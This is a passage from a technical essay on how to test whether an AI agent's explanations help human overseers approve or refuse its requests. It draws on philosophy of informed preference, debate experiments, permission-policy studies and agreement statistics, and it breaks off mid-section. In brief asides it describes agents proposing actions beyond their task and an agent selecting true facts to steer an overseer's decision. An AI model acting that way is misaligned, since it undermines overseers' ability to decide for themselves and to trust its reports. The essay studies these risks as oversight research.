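A tester who calls a request bad assumes that someone who knew all the relevant facts would refuse it. But two people can know the same facts and still give different answers, so the tester also has to decide whose answer counts. One candidate is the *informed reference decision*, which is the answer the overseer would have given with all the relevant information, or the best available stand-in for that answer. Nobody can observe the overseer's informed answer, because the overseer didn't have the information. A tester needs to define that answer before looking for a stand-in.

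### Best, expert and informed decisions

"What was the right answer to this request?" can mean which answer would have had the best outcome, what an expert would have answered, or what this overseer, with their own values and responsibilities, would have answered if informed.

Suppose the regulation that might protect the archive is ambiguous, so that even someone who had read it and every file would see a 5% chance that it applies. A records expert who uses the original payoffs would approve the deletion, because its expected value is 4.5. The overseer has to answer to the regulator and counts an unlawful deletion as a loss of 300. With that loss, the expected value of approving is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so the overseer would refuse. The expert and the overseer agree on every fact and differ only in how heavily they weigh legal risk.

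A court later rules on whether the regulation covers the archive. If it doesn't, approving would have had the best outcome; otherwise, refusing would have.

Using the informed overseer's answer as the standard avoids two mistakes. Suppose the agent explains the ambiguity perfectly and the overseer refuses. A tester who used the expert's answer as the standard would wrongly conclude that the overseer misunderstood. If the standard were the best outcome, the same explanation would pass or fail depending on a ruling that neither the expert nor the overseer could have known.

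Experts may also know things that the agent doesn't. The records expert might know that the regulator has never penalised anyone for deleting files of this kind. The expert's answer could then be better than the informed overseer's, but no explanation from the agent could have given the overseer that fact.

If a company thinks its overseer worries too much about legal risk, a clearer explanation won't settle the disagreement. The company can instead tell the overseer to use a loss of 100, or send legally risky requests to someone else. The overseer's role also limits which personal values count. If the company has set the loss at 100 but the overseer privately uses 300 for fear of being blamed, the informed reference decision should use 100.

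Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) write in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that common training methods follow a human supervisor's immediate wishes instead of her "extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced that phrase in 2004 to mean roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Moral philosophers had already been debating a similar idea for decades.

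### Full-information theories of value

Philosophers developed *full-information theories* to answer a much broader question, which is what makes something good for a person. These theories define it as what the person would want if they were informed, because what people actually want can be bad for them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the standard example of someone who wants a strong drug because they don't know its long-term effects.

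*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He counted only facts available at the time.

An informed person may not want what an uninformed person needs, though. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person would already know the time, so they wouldn't want to look it up.

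Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. He imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A's good is what this informed version, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton designed this version to avoid the *conditional fallacy*, the mistake of defining something by what would happen under a condition that would itself change the thing being defined.

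Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. As Zhuang (2025) retells it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, an informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

### Can one person hold all the information?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One of his main arguments runs roughly as follows.

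1. An informed self has to compare the lives the person could lead.
2. Some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them.
3. Experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. So no informed self can judge all the lives fairly.

The encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* discusses falling in love and changing one's place in society as experiences that may change a person in this way. Sobel considers a way around the third premise, in which the informed self lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a life along with many other lives may be very different from living it, and that the process might drive the person mad.

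Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that there may be no standpoint from which to compare different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of character. To appreciate both, someone would have to change character so completely that they would have no stable personality left from which to prefer one.

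Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply to knowing everything about one's options. They might not apply to a theory that requires only "all she is capable of knowing."

Another reply replaces the single adviser with many. In the model that crazy88 and the co-author discuss, informed versions of a person, each with a different history, vote and trade like members of a parliament, so no version has to live several lives or forget any. The model also deals with another of Sobel's objections, that a person's informed selves at different ages may give conflicting advice. But no member has experienced every life, so if the second premise is true, they may all misjudge some options.

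The order in which someone learns things raises a separate problem. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, points out that a person who reads a certain novel before having a certain experience may end up with different values from someone who does the two in the opposite order. Both have the same information, so "full information" doesn't determine which of them is the adviser. Carlsmith considers two replies. Perhaps the different orders lead to similar values, or perhaps they don't, but the resulting vagueness is tolerable, just as some people are bald although nobody can say exactly how little hair that requires.

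### Why follow the adviser?

Treating the informed self as an adviser solves the problem of the film times, but it assumes that the adviser wants to help the person. Shemmer imagines an informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. That preference would hardly show that hard work is good for the actual self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent makes the theory circular, because a benevolent adviser is one who tries to promote the person's good, which is what the theory is supposed to define. Sobel adds that an adviser used to a vastly better existence might judge the actual person's life so limited that the person would be better off dead.

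Rosati objects that people may not care what their advisers want. For example, someone who upsets friends by pointing out their faults may lack the empathy that the adviser must have to understand how the friends feel. The actual person might then not care that the adviser wants them to be more tactful. She also argues that a theory based on a person's current motivations can't properly answer questions about what kind of person to become. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals for themselves are part of their current motivations.

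Shemmer's solution is to let an adviser want something for the actual person only if it would be rational for that person to adopt the desire on learning of the advice. This requires a justification that the person, or someone they have good reason to trust, could understand. A warning that a glass contains petrol instead of gin meets this condition, because the person wants to stay alive and could have the glass checked. A recommendation of vanilla ice cream to someone who has tried only chocolate does not, according to Shemmer, unless it serves something the person already wants. He concedes that the restricted theory no longer fits ordinary ideas about what is good for people.

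David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires determine value should look to informed desires. As Sobel explains in his 2009 paper, Enoch compares the informed self to a watch. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, it couldn't be wrong, and there would be no reason to charge it. Likewise, if desires determine what is good, improving them seems pointless unless there is already a right answer for them to match. Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of the options they are choosing between. An ice cream taster cleanses the palate between flavours to find out what each one tastes like, without assuming that one is objectively best.

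### How much of this applies to one request

Lonnie wants to feel better but lacks a fact about how to do it. Even critics of full-information theories have little trouble with such cases. Carlsmith calls them instrumental mistakes and regards correcting them as the easy part. The difficulties mostly concern what to want for its own sake. In Zhuang's variation, a person might become a music fan after hearing music for the first time. An informed version of that person would want to go to a nearby festival, but Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual person, who may feel nothing for music, a reason to go.

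The archive request is much more like Lonnie's case. The overseer wants to free up storage without breaking the law, but doesn't know what the archive contains or what the law requires. They can learn both by reading, without living another life or developing a different personality, so Sobel's second premise doesn't apply. Enoch's challenge is also easy to answer here, because the overseer can be right or wrong about whether the law protects the archive.

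Evaluating explanations is also a more modest purpose than defining value. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, a definition of value has to give a plausible answer in every case, but a method of finding out what someone values can be useful without being perfect. A tester needs the informed reference decision only to evaluate explanations, and can set aside a few requests where it is unclear what the overseer would have decided.

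The difference between wanting and advising still matters because an overseer can ask for more information instead of approving or refusing. An informed overseer would never ask, just as the informed filmgoer would never look up the film, but asking may be the most sensible response to a poor explanation. A tester shouldn't count the request as a wrong answer, but should give the overseer the information and compare their final decision with the informed overseer's.

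Two overseers who both choose to take over a task may not be making the same decision. If the task is to delete files, an overseer who knows which ones the law protects might take over and delete the others by hand. An overseer who takes over without knowing this could erase the protected files, so an informed adviser would tell them to refuse instead. A tester should therefore count the two overseers as agreeing only if both know which files to keep.

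### A narrower definition

For a deference query, the informed reference decision can be defined as the answer the overseer would give under three conditions:

1. The overseer keeps their present values, role and knowledge.
2. They also know the facts the AI holds that bear on the available answers.
3. They have enough time to think the facts through.

We keep the overseer's values for the same reason that philosophers based a person's good on desires. As *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* puts it, the standard for judging someone's life shouldn't be "completely alien" to that person's own goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposes a similar method for AI systems. The AI would model how a person makes decisions, separate their basic values from their beliefs, and replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach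 believing it to be water, the AI would work out that they want water.

Carlsmith doubts that human values can be separated so neatly from beliefs. People have a jumble of feelings, habits and opinions, unlike a robot that might have its goal written in one place in its program. For a single request, the overseer can avoid part of this problem by fixing the important trade-off in advance. An overseer who counts a lawful deletion as a gain of 10 and an unlawful one as a loss of 300 should approve only if the chance that the law protects the archive is below 10 in 310, or about 3.2%. Facts about the archive can then change the estimated chance without changing the threshold.

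The second condition depends on what it means for the agent to "hold" a fact. On the most practical reading, the agent holds every fact in the material it has seen, because a tester can check the material but can't easily check what the agent noticed. If the agent opened the auditor's letter asking the company to keep the files, the informed overseer knows about the letter, even if the agent overlooked it or left it out of the explanation. The agent's mistaken beliefs don't count as facts.

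If the letter is in a folder the agent never opened, the informed overseer doesn't know about it either and may approve a deletion that turns out badly. The informed decision then differs from the best one because the agent didn't search thoroughly, and a better account of what it found wouldn't have helped. But the agent's information includes the fact that it never opened the folder, and an overseer who knew this might refuse the deletion until someone had looked inside.

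An overseer has had enough time to think about a deference query once further thought would no longer change their answer. Carlsmith describes trying to specify an ideal process of reflection and finding no natural place to stop. If ten copies of a person could think about a question for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies for a billion? But a deference query has only a few possible answers, so the overseer doesn't have to settle all their values before their answer stops changing.

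The order in which an overseer learns the facts can still affect the decision. An overseer who first reads that nobody has opened the archive for six years might dismiss the auditor's letter as a formality, while one who starts with the letter might refuse at once. If such differences persist after plenty of thought, there is no single informed reference decision, and a tester who picks one order is also picking the decision. It would be more honest to record that informed overseers could reach either one.

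### Facts the overseer lacks the concepts to grasp

Suppose the company's storage system saves space by keeping only one copy of any data that appears in several places. Some backups depend on data in the archive, and because of a fault in the system, deleting the archive would make three of them unreadable. The agent has found this out, but the overseer has never heard of shared storage.

The overseer doesn't need to understand the mechanism in detail. They can be told the consequence in terms they already understand, such as "Deleting this archive will destroy three backups", and with enough time they could also learn the basic idea of the mechanism. Either way, they would decide using their own values, so the definition works.

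What an overseer would have decided with full information is less clear if understanding would take years. An overseer who trained as a storage engineer might come to care more about tidy systems and less about legal risk, and the resulting decision would be close to an expert's. A tester can instead apply Shemmer's requirement and ask whether someone the overseer has good reason to trust could check the claim. If the company's own engineer can confirm that the backups would be lost, the informed overseer can rely on the engineer, as people rely on doctors.

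Carlsmith imagines a vastly enhanced version of himself who recommends filling the world with intricate machinery that computes something Carlsmith has no concept for. The enhanced self can describe it only as "kind of like happiness", and insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Neither Carlsmith nor anyone else can check whether the enhanced self has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

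A future AI might similarly hold a decisive fact that no human could understand or verify. The definition would then give no clear answer, because an overseer who could understand the fact would be very different from the actual one. The actual overseer could still decide based on how reliable the AI has been on similar claims, but they would be deciding whether to trust the AI. A tester should not record that decision as the one the overseer would have made if they had understood the fact.

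### Facts that change what the overseer cares about

Suppose the law doesn't protect the archive, but the archive contains letters from the families of workers killed in a harbour accident. Without reading the letters, the overseer would have approved the deletion for a gain of 10. After reading them, the overseer feels that destroying them would be a loss of 15, so approving is now worth −5.

The overseer may have always cared about grieving families and simply not known that the archive concerned any. In that case, the letters showed the overseer what was at stake without changing the overseer's values. Sobel has this kind of correction in mind when he argues that information gives people a more accurate idea of their options. A tester could look for such values by asking beforehand, "If an archive contained personal letters about a fatal accident, would you want to keep it?" If the overseer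 says yes, the informed reference decision is to refuse.

If the overseer honestly says no and then changes their mind while reading, the two sets of values give different answers. Bykvist discusses a similar problem in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, where someone knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. Their preferences can't settle which is better, because those preferences depend on the choice. In the archive case, the overseer's preferences depend on whether they read the letters.

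Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. One could call the novel brainwashing or a more compelling vision of life, and readers would take the second view after reading it. He considers a test that counts against persuasion if it would have worked whatever its content. But this test isn't enough, because some messages might manipulate people through their content.

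The narrower definition uses the values the overseer had before reading, so the reference decision is to approve. People sometimes learn what matters by reading about other people's lives, and this definition treats such learning as irrelevant. But if the definition used the overseer's values after reading, an agent could select true facts that made the overseer want whatever the agent proposed, and a tester would have to conclude that the agent had informed the overseer well. The company may also have authorized the overseer to decide about storage but not to adopt new aims on its behalf. A tester can record the decision under each set of values, and the company can decide whether its overseers should be free to act on what they learned from the letters.

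## Building an informed reference decision and measuring agreement with it

There are several ways to approximate the informed reference decision, and they go wrong in different ways. For example, an expert may apply the wrong values, and an overseer who decides a second time may stick to their first answer.

### Withholding information that exists

The simplest method requires a case about which the tester already has the full information. The tester shows that information to some people and hides it from others. In the archive example, one group of overseers could take their time reading the folder, the regulation and the correspondence, while another group sees only the agent's explanation. The informed group's answers then serve as the reference.

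*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this with science fiction stories. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. In a *debate*, two people who had the story each argued for a different answer and could quote short passages, up to about 1.8% of the story per round. In a *consultancy*, one person who had the story argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was right half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

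A deference query is more like a consultancy, because the agent proposing the action is usually the only one explaining the case. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

The reference answers came from an existing dataset. For each question in the experiment, three or five people had read the story without a time limit, and all of them had chosen the right answer. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story had chosen a wrong one. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

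The design is clean because the judges and the readers differ in almost nothing but access to the story. The reference is also unusually firm because the experiment left out questions that careful readers had answered differently, whereas a real set of requests would include disputed ones. A tester can withhold only information that somebody has already found. If nobody has opened the folder with the auditor's letter, the explanation can get full marks for leading overseers to the same mistake as the informed group.

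### Experts as stand-ins

Sometimes overseers lack a skill they can't learn quickly from a document. For such cases, Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021, which uses a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result only at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants questioned an unreliable chatbot while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a story they had only five minutes to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

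No experts took part, because both sets of questions came with answer keys. The researchers also left out one of the five participants in each task. On the exam questions, the person left out had scored 84% without the chatbot, compared with 57% for the others. Sandwiching requires participants to lack something the model can provide. Likewise, a test of explanations needs overseers who do worse with a bare prompt than with the full evidence, so that there is room for an explanation to improve their performance.

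More recent experiments have replaced other parts of the sandwich with models. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who want a website but can't specify it the way a professional would. The system asks the user multiple-choice questions about one part of the site at a time, then writes a requirements document. The score is the share of the user's true requirements that the document satisfies. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55%, compared with 36% for free-form conversation.

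In the main experiment, one language model played the user and another did the scoring. The true requirements came from documents that models had written about real websites. This makes the reference complete and easy to check, but it also fixes the user's wishes in advance, so the results can't show whether a person who learned more about the options would have wanted something else.

Expert judgement has a related weakness, since experts who decide a request apply their own values. A tester can avoid this by asking them for estimates instead of decisions. If a records expert puts the chance that the law protects the archive at 5%, that is above the 3.2% threshold of the overseer who counts an unlawful deletion as a loss of 300, so the reference decision is to refuse, even if the expert would have approved.

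This doesn't help if the estimates are wrong, and experts can all make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. A panel of those physicists would have agreed and been wrong. Whether a regulation covers an archive is a much clearer question than that, but an agent might also ask whether an experiment is safe enough to run.

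### Asking the same overseer again

A tester who wants the reference decision to reflect the overseer's own values can have the overseer decide twice. The overseer first decides after reading the agent's explanation, then receives all the evidence and as much time as they want, and decides again. The second decision is the reference.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a research talk, proposes something similar for people who ask an AI for one thing and need another. An AI helps them work out what they really want, and they then say whether their original request was a mistake. The speaker concedes that an AI could manipulate someone into calling the request a mistake. For a deference query, the evidence for the second decision should therefore come directly from the files, not from the agent.

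The bigger worry is anchoring, which also affected people's estimates of apartment prices. Overseers who have just approved a deletion may be reluctant to reverse themselves. Their second answers will then match their first too often, making the explanation look better than it was.

Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by adding a second group who see all the evidence before giving any answer. Suppose 60% of overseers approve after reading the explanation, and 40% approve when they reconsider with the full evidence. In the second group, only 25% approve. The 15-point difference between 40% and 25% is an estimate of the anchoring. The explanation therefore raised approvals by about 35 points above the informed rate, rather than the 20 points suggested by the reconsidered answers.

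People also change their minds without learning anything new. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found roughly 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Decisions about storage are probably more stable, but a tester can check by giving some overseers the full evidence twice, a few weeks apart. If 8% of their answers change, a similar amount of disagreement between the explained and informed answers may have nothing to do with the explanation.

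### The debate study and prior beliefs

Recording people's answers before they see any explanation shows what they already believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in a set of experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants had to say which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject was true. One pair concerned 1970s American policy on supersonic aircraft, and a person who thought such aircraft had never existed was likely to choose the false statement. The researchers balanced each experiment so that about half the participants began with a false general belief of this kind.

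In the main debate experiment, participants gave a first answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, where a single copy argued for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the variation expected by chance.

The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the group's low starting point exaggerates it. People who abandoned their beliefs and guessed would score 50%, so just over half of the 16-point gain only brought the group up to chance. The debate group also began 10 points below the consultancy group, and after the explanations the two were about 9 points apart. The reference is also uncertain, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them.

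Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, with mixed results.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Most of these models already knew the answers, so they had little to gain. When the researchers told the models to start from a belief that was true in half the cases and false in the other half, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 10 points and Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse. A tester who uses a weaker model in place of a human overseer could conclude that the same explanations help or harm, depending on which model they used.

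Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Overseers often need to do both, learning new information and giving up a belief. For example, they don't know what is in the archive, and they may also be sure that a folder called "old" contains nothing important.

### Rules written in advance

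Overseers can also write rules before any request arrives, so the agent's wording can't influence them. The tester then applies the rules to the full facts of each case. Medicine has long used advance directives in a similar way. In them, people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write one, and existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

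Rules for AI agents have the same problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Beforehand, 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and an "ask" rule gives a tester no reference decision.

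These participants had also said beforehand how the assistant should handle some example actions. In 56 cases, they had answered "never" to an example, but their rule was "ask", so the assistant requested permission when the matching action came up. They approved 24 of these requests. Yan couldn't determine why. The participants may have answered the hypothetical question too broadly, or they may have approved the action carelessly. A tester with only the two conflicting answers can't tell which is closer to the informed decision.

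The assigned task isn't a safe substitute for an informed reference decision, because what people have authorised can differ from what they would want if asked. Yan defined any action the task didn't call for as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yet 98 of the 109 people asked to approve that call did so, and many of them may simply have been glad of the help.

More specific rules would settle more cases. "Never delete payroll records less than seven years old" gives a definite answer once someone has looked inside the archive, and so does a limit on the acceptable chance of breaking the law. But rules cover only what their author thought of. An overseer who never imagined finding letters from bereaved families in a storage folder won't have written a rule about them.

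### Why past approvals are not a reference

A company that has used an agent for a year may have thousands of records of its overseers clicking "allow". These records may not be good evidence of what the overseers want, but some permission systems already use past decisions to predict future ones.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee, describing work due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything". In Yan's experiment, the group with standing rules had 148 actions that went beyond the task, and people had personally approved 133 of them.

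Even careful approvals would be the wrong standard, because overseers gave them with the limited information that the explanation is supposed to improve on. Suppose an overseer last year approved every deletion from prompts that gave no explanation, including deletions of legally protected archives. This year the agent explains its requests, and the overseer starts refusing the unlawful ones. If agreement is measured against last year's approvals, each of these refusals counts as a failure, while an explanation that taught the overseer nothing would get a perfect score.

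Past approvals become useful if overseers review them later, when they know the facts. Yan ended each session with a list of the actions the assistant had carried out, and participants marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". A company could do the same with a random sample of old requests, adding what it has since learned about each. The sample should include refused requests, or it will miss the good ones that overseers turned down.

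### Estimating how informed people choose

When nobody can inform the overseer, a tester can look at how similar people choose when they have the information. Larry Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, used this approach on American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. From survey data, he estimated how each of several social characteristics related to voting at different levels of political knowledge, then predicted how every voter would have voted with the highest level.

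The predicted probability of voting for a given candidate differed from the actual probability by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters. The same cancellation can mislead a tester who compares only approval rates. Overseers with an explanation and overseers with the full evidence might both approve 80% of requests but approve different ones.

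The method assumes that an uninformed person, once informed, would choose like an informed person with the same recorded characteristics. But people who follow politics closely may differ from those who don't in ways the survey didn't record. Similarly, overseers who read every file may be naturally more cautious, so what they read may not explain all their refusals. Randomly choosing who gets the full evidence avoids this problem, but a tester working from old records can't do that.

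Doctors have the same problem of a missing answer when a patient can't communicate. In most American states, a relative or other surrogate has to make the decision that the patient would have made, a standard called *substituted judgement*. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a long coma, and 2,595 surrogates separately predicted their answers.

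The surrogates were right in about 68% of cases. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that accuracy was 79% for situations involving the patient's current health but 58% for those involving dementia. A tester shouldn't assume that a close colleague knows what an overseer would decide, particularly in unfamiliar situations.

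Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

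Newer proposals would train a language model on what the patient has written. Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the writings show what the patient wants, someone can read them directly, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on other people's preferences. The objection also applies to overseers. If an overseer wrote in an email that the company must keep anything connected with the harbour project, a tester can use the email itself.

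### Scoring knowledge and fit with values

Another medical approach is to score whether patients know the relevant facts and whether their choices fit their stated values, which avoids having to predict anyone's decision. Trials of *decision aids* can use both measures. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a patient's options, with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient consider what matters most.

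The largest summary of this research is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants, according to Jenkins in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*. Compared with patients who received usual care, those who received decision aids knew more, judged risks more accurately, and made choices that more clearly matched their values.

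A test of explanations could score the same two things. Before the request, the overseer rates how bad an unlawful deletion would be. After reading the explanation, they estimate the chance that the law protects the archive, then approve or refuse. The tester checks the estimate against the files and whether the decision follows from the estimate and the rating. An overseer who rates the harm at 300, estimates a 5% chance and approves has understood the facts but not applied them. If they instead estimate a 1% chance and approve, their decision follows from their estimate, but the estimate is wrong.

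The two scores show where an explanation failed, which a single reference answer can't. But asking for values and probabilities may make overseers think harder than they would at work. Overseers need to state their values before deciding, because otherwise they may describe them in a way that justifies the decision.

### Measuring agreement

With a reference in place, the obvious score is the share of requests on which the overseer gives the reference answer. But if the reference decision is to approve 80 of 100 deletion requests, an overseer who approves everything without reading scores 80%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

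kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if they were unrelated but each kept its own approval rate. For the overseer who approves everything, it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, so kappa is 0. An overseer who approves 70 of the good requests and 10 of the bad ones also has an observed agreement of 80%, but chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.38.

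Kappa can be surprisingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 emergency patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and asked the people with them to decide for the patient. The answers matched in 96% of the pairs, but kappa was only 0.18. Since 97.5% of each group said yes, unrelated answers would have matched 95% of the time.

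Bryant and colleagues think *Gwet's AC1*, which calculates chance agreement differently, may be more meaningful here. It gives 0.96, but only five patients refused the drug, and the surrogates identified just one of them. Kappa is low because of this failure, while AC1 stays high despite it. In the archive example, AC1 would be higher for the overseer who approves everything (0.76) than for the one who refuses half the bad requests (0.71). Kappa is therefore better for approval prompts, preferably reported with the number of good and bad requests the overseer approved.

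Informed judges also disagree with one another, which limits how high any overseer can score. In Yan's project, three people labelled what software tools could do, such as whether they handled sensitive data, and reached a kappa of 0.89. Judging quality is harder. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert reviewers looked for serious defects in social science research produced with AI, and kappa averaged 0.67 across pairs of reviewers. If half the work had been defective, two reviewers would have agreed about 84% of the time.

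Suppose each informed judge independently gives the best-supported answer to 90% of requests. Two of them will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of requests. If one judge's answers are the reference, an overseer who understood everything as well as the judges would score only 82%, so a score of 80% is close to the maximum. Using the majority answer of three judges raises the limit to about 88%.

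These figures assume that the judges err independently, so they should answer before talking to one another. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion after a debate did not improve people's accuracy, and requiring a consensus lowered the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 from 49% to 44%. People's results were best when their separate votes were combined, with more weight given to confident ones. Accuracy then rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

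If informed judges remain split over a request, dropping it from the test makes the explanation look more effective than it will be in practice. Treating the majority answer as correct makes the explanation look less effective, because it counts reasonable overseers as wrong. A tester can report disputed requests separately and compare the approval rate among informed judges with the rate among overseers who read the agent's explanation. If 60% of the judges refuse a request and 95% of the overseers approve it, the explanation has misled many of the overseers, even though the request has no single right answer.

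Agreement also counts every mismatch equally, although wrongly approving the deletion of a protected archive does far more damage than wrongly refusing to delete an unprotected one.

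## How much of the value of the missing information an explanation recovers

Scoring overseers by what their decisions earn gives each mistake its proper weight. The usual tool for this is the *value of information*, the gain in expected payoff from choosing after seeing some information instead of before. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of answer *a* when the state of the world is *s*, let *v* be the message the chooser receives, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then:

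value of information = E over *v* [ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) given *v* ) ] − max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) )

In the first term, the chooser can answer each message differently. In the second, one answer has to serve for every case.

The *expected value of perfect information* is what someone would gain by learning the true state before choosing:

expected value of perfect information = E over *s* [ max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*) ] − max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) )

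In the archive example, the best choice without information is to refuse, which earns 0. Someone who always knew whether the law required the archive would approve 80% of such requests, gaining 10 on each, and refuse the rest. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 0 = 8 per request.

An AI agent can use the same quantity to decide whether to ask a human a question. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision and subtracts a penalty for asking. It then asks the question with the highest result, provided that result is positive. An explanation, by contrast, gives information from the agent to the human.

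### What the agent's evidence is worth

The agent rarely knows the true state. Suppose it checks the archive against the regulations, and the check returns "clear" for 90% of legally unprotected archives and 5% of protected ones. In 1,000 requests, the results would be as follows.

| Result of the check | Unprotected archives | Protected archives | Total payoff from approving them all |
|---|---|---|---|
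| Clear | 720 | 10 | 7,200 − 1,000 = +6,200 |
| Not clear | 80 | 190 | 800 − 19,000 = −18,200 |

The best policy is to approve the clear archives and refuse the others, which earns 6,200, or 6.2 per request. The agent's evidence is therefore worth 6.2 per request. The missing 1.8 is due to the check's own errors, so a better explanation of the same check can't recover it.

The average value of 6.2 comes entirely from the "clear" results, each worth about 8.5 to the overseer. A "not clear" result is worth nothing, because the overseer would have refused without it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the average value of a kind of information from its value in a single case.

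Adding the values of separate facts doesn't give their combined value either. In the earlier example, the retention label and the register are each worth 0 alone but 3 together. This is because approving every archive with neither a label nor a register entry gains 8 per request from the unprotected archives and loses 5 from the protected ones.

### The share one overseer recovers

The *share of value recovered* compares what an overseer gains with what the full information would have allowed:

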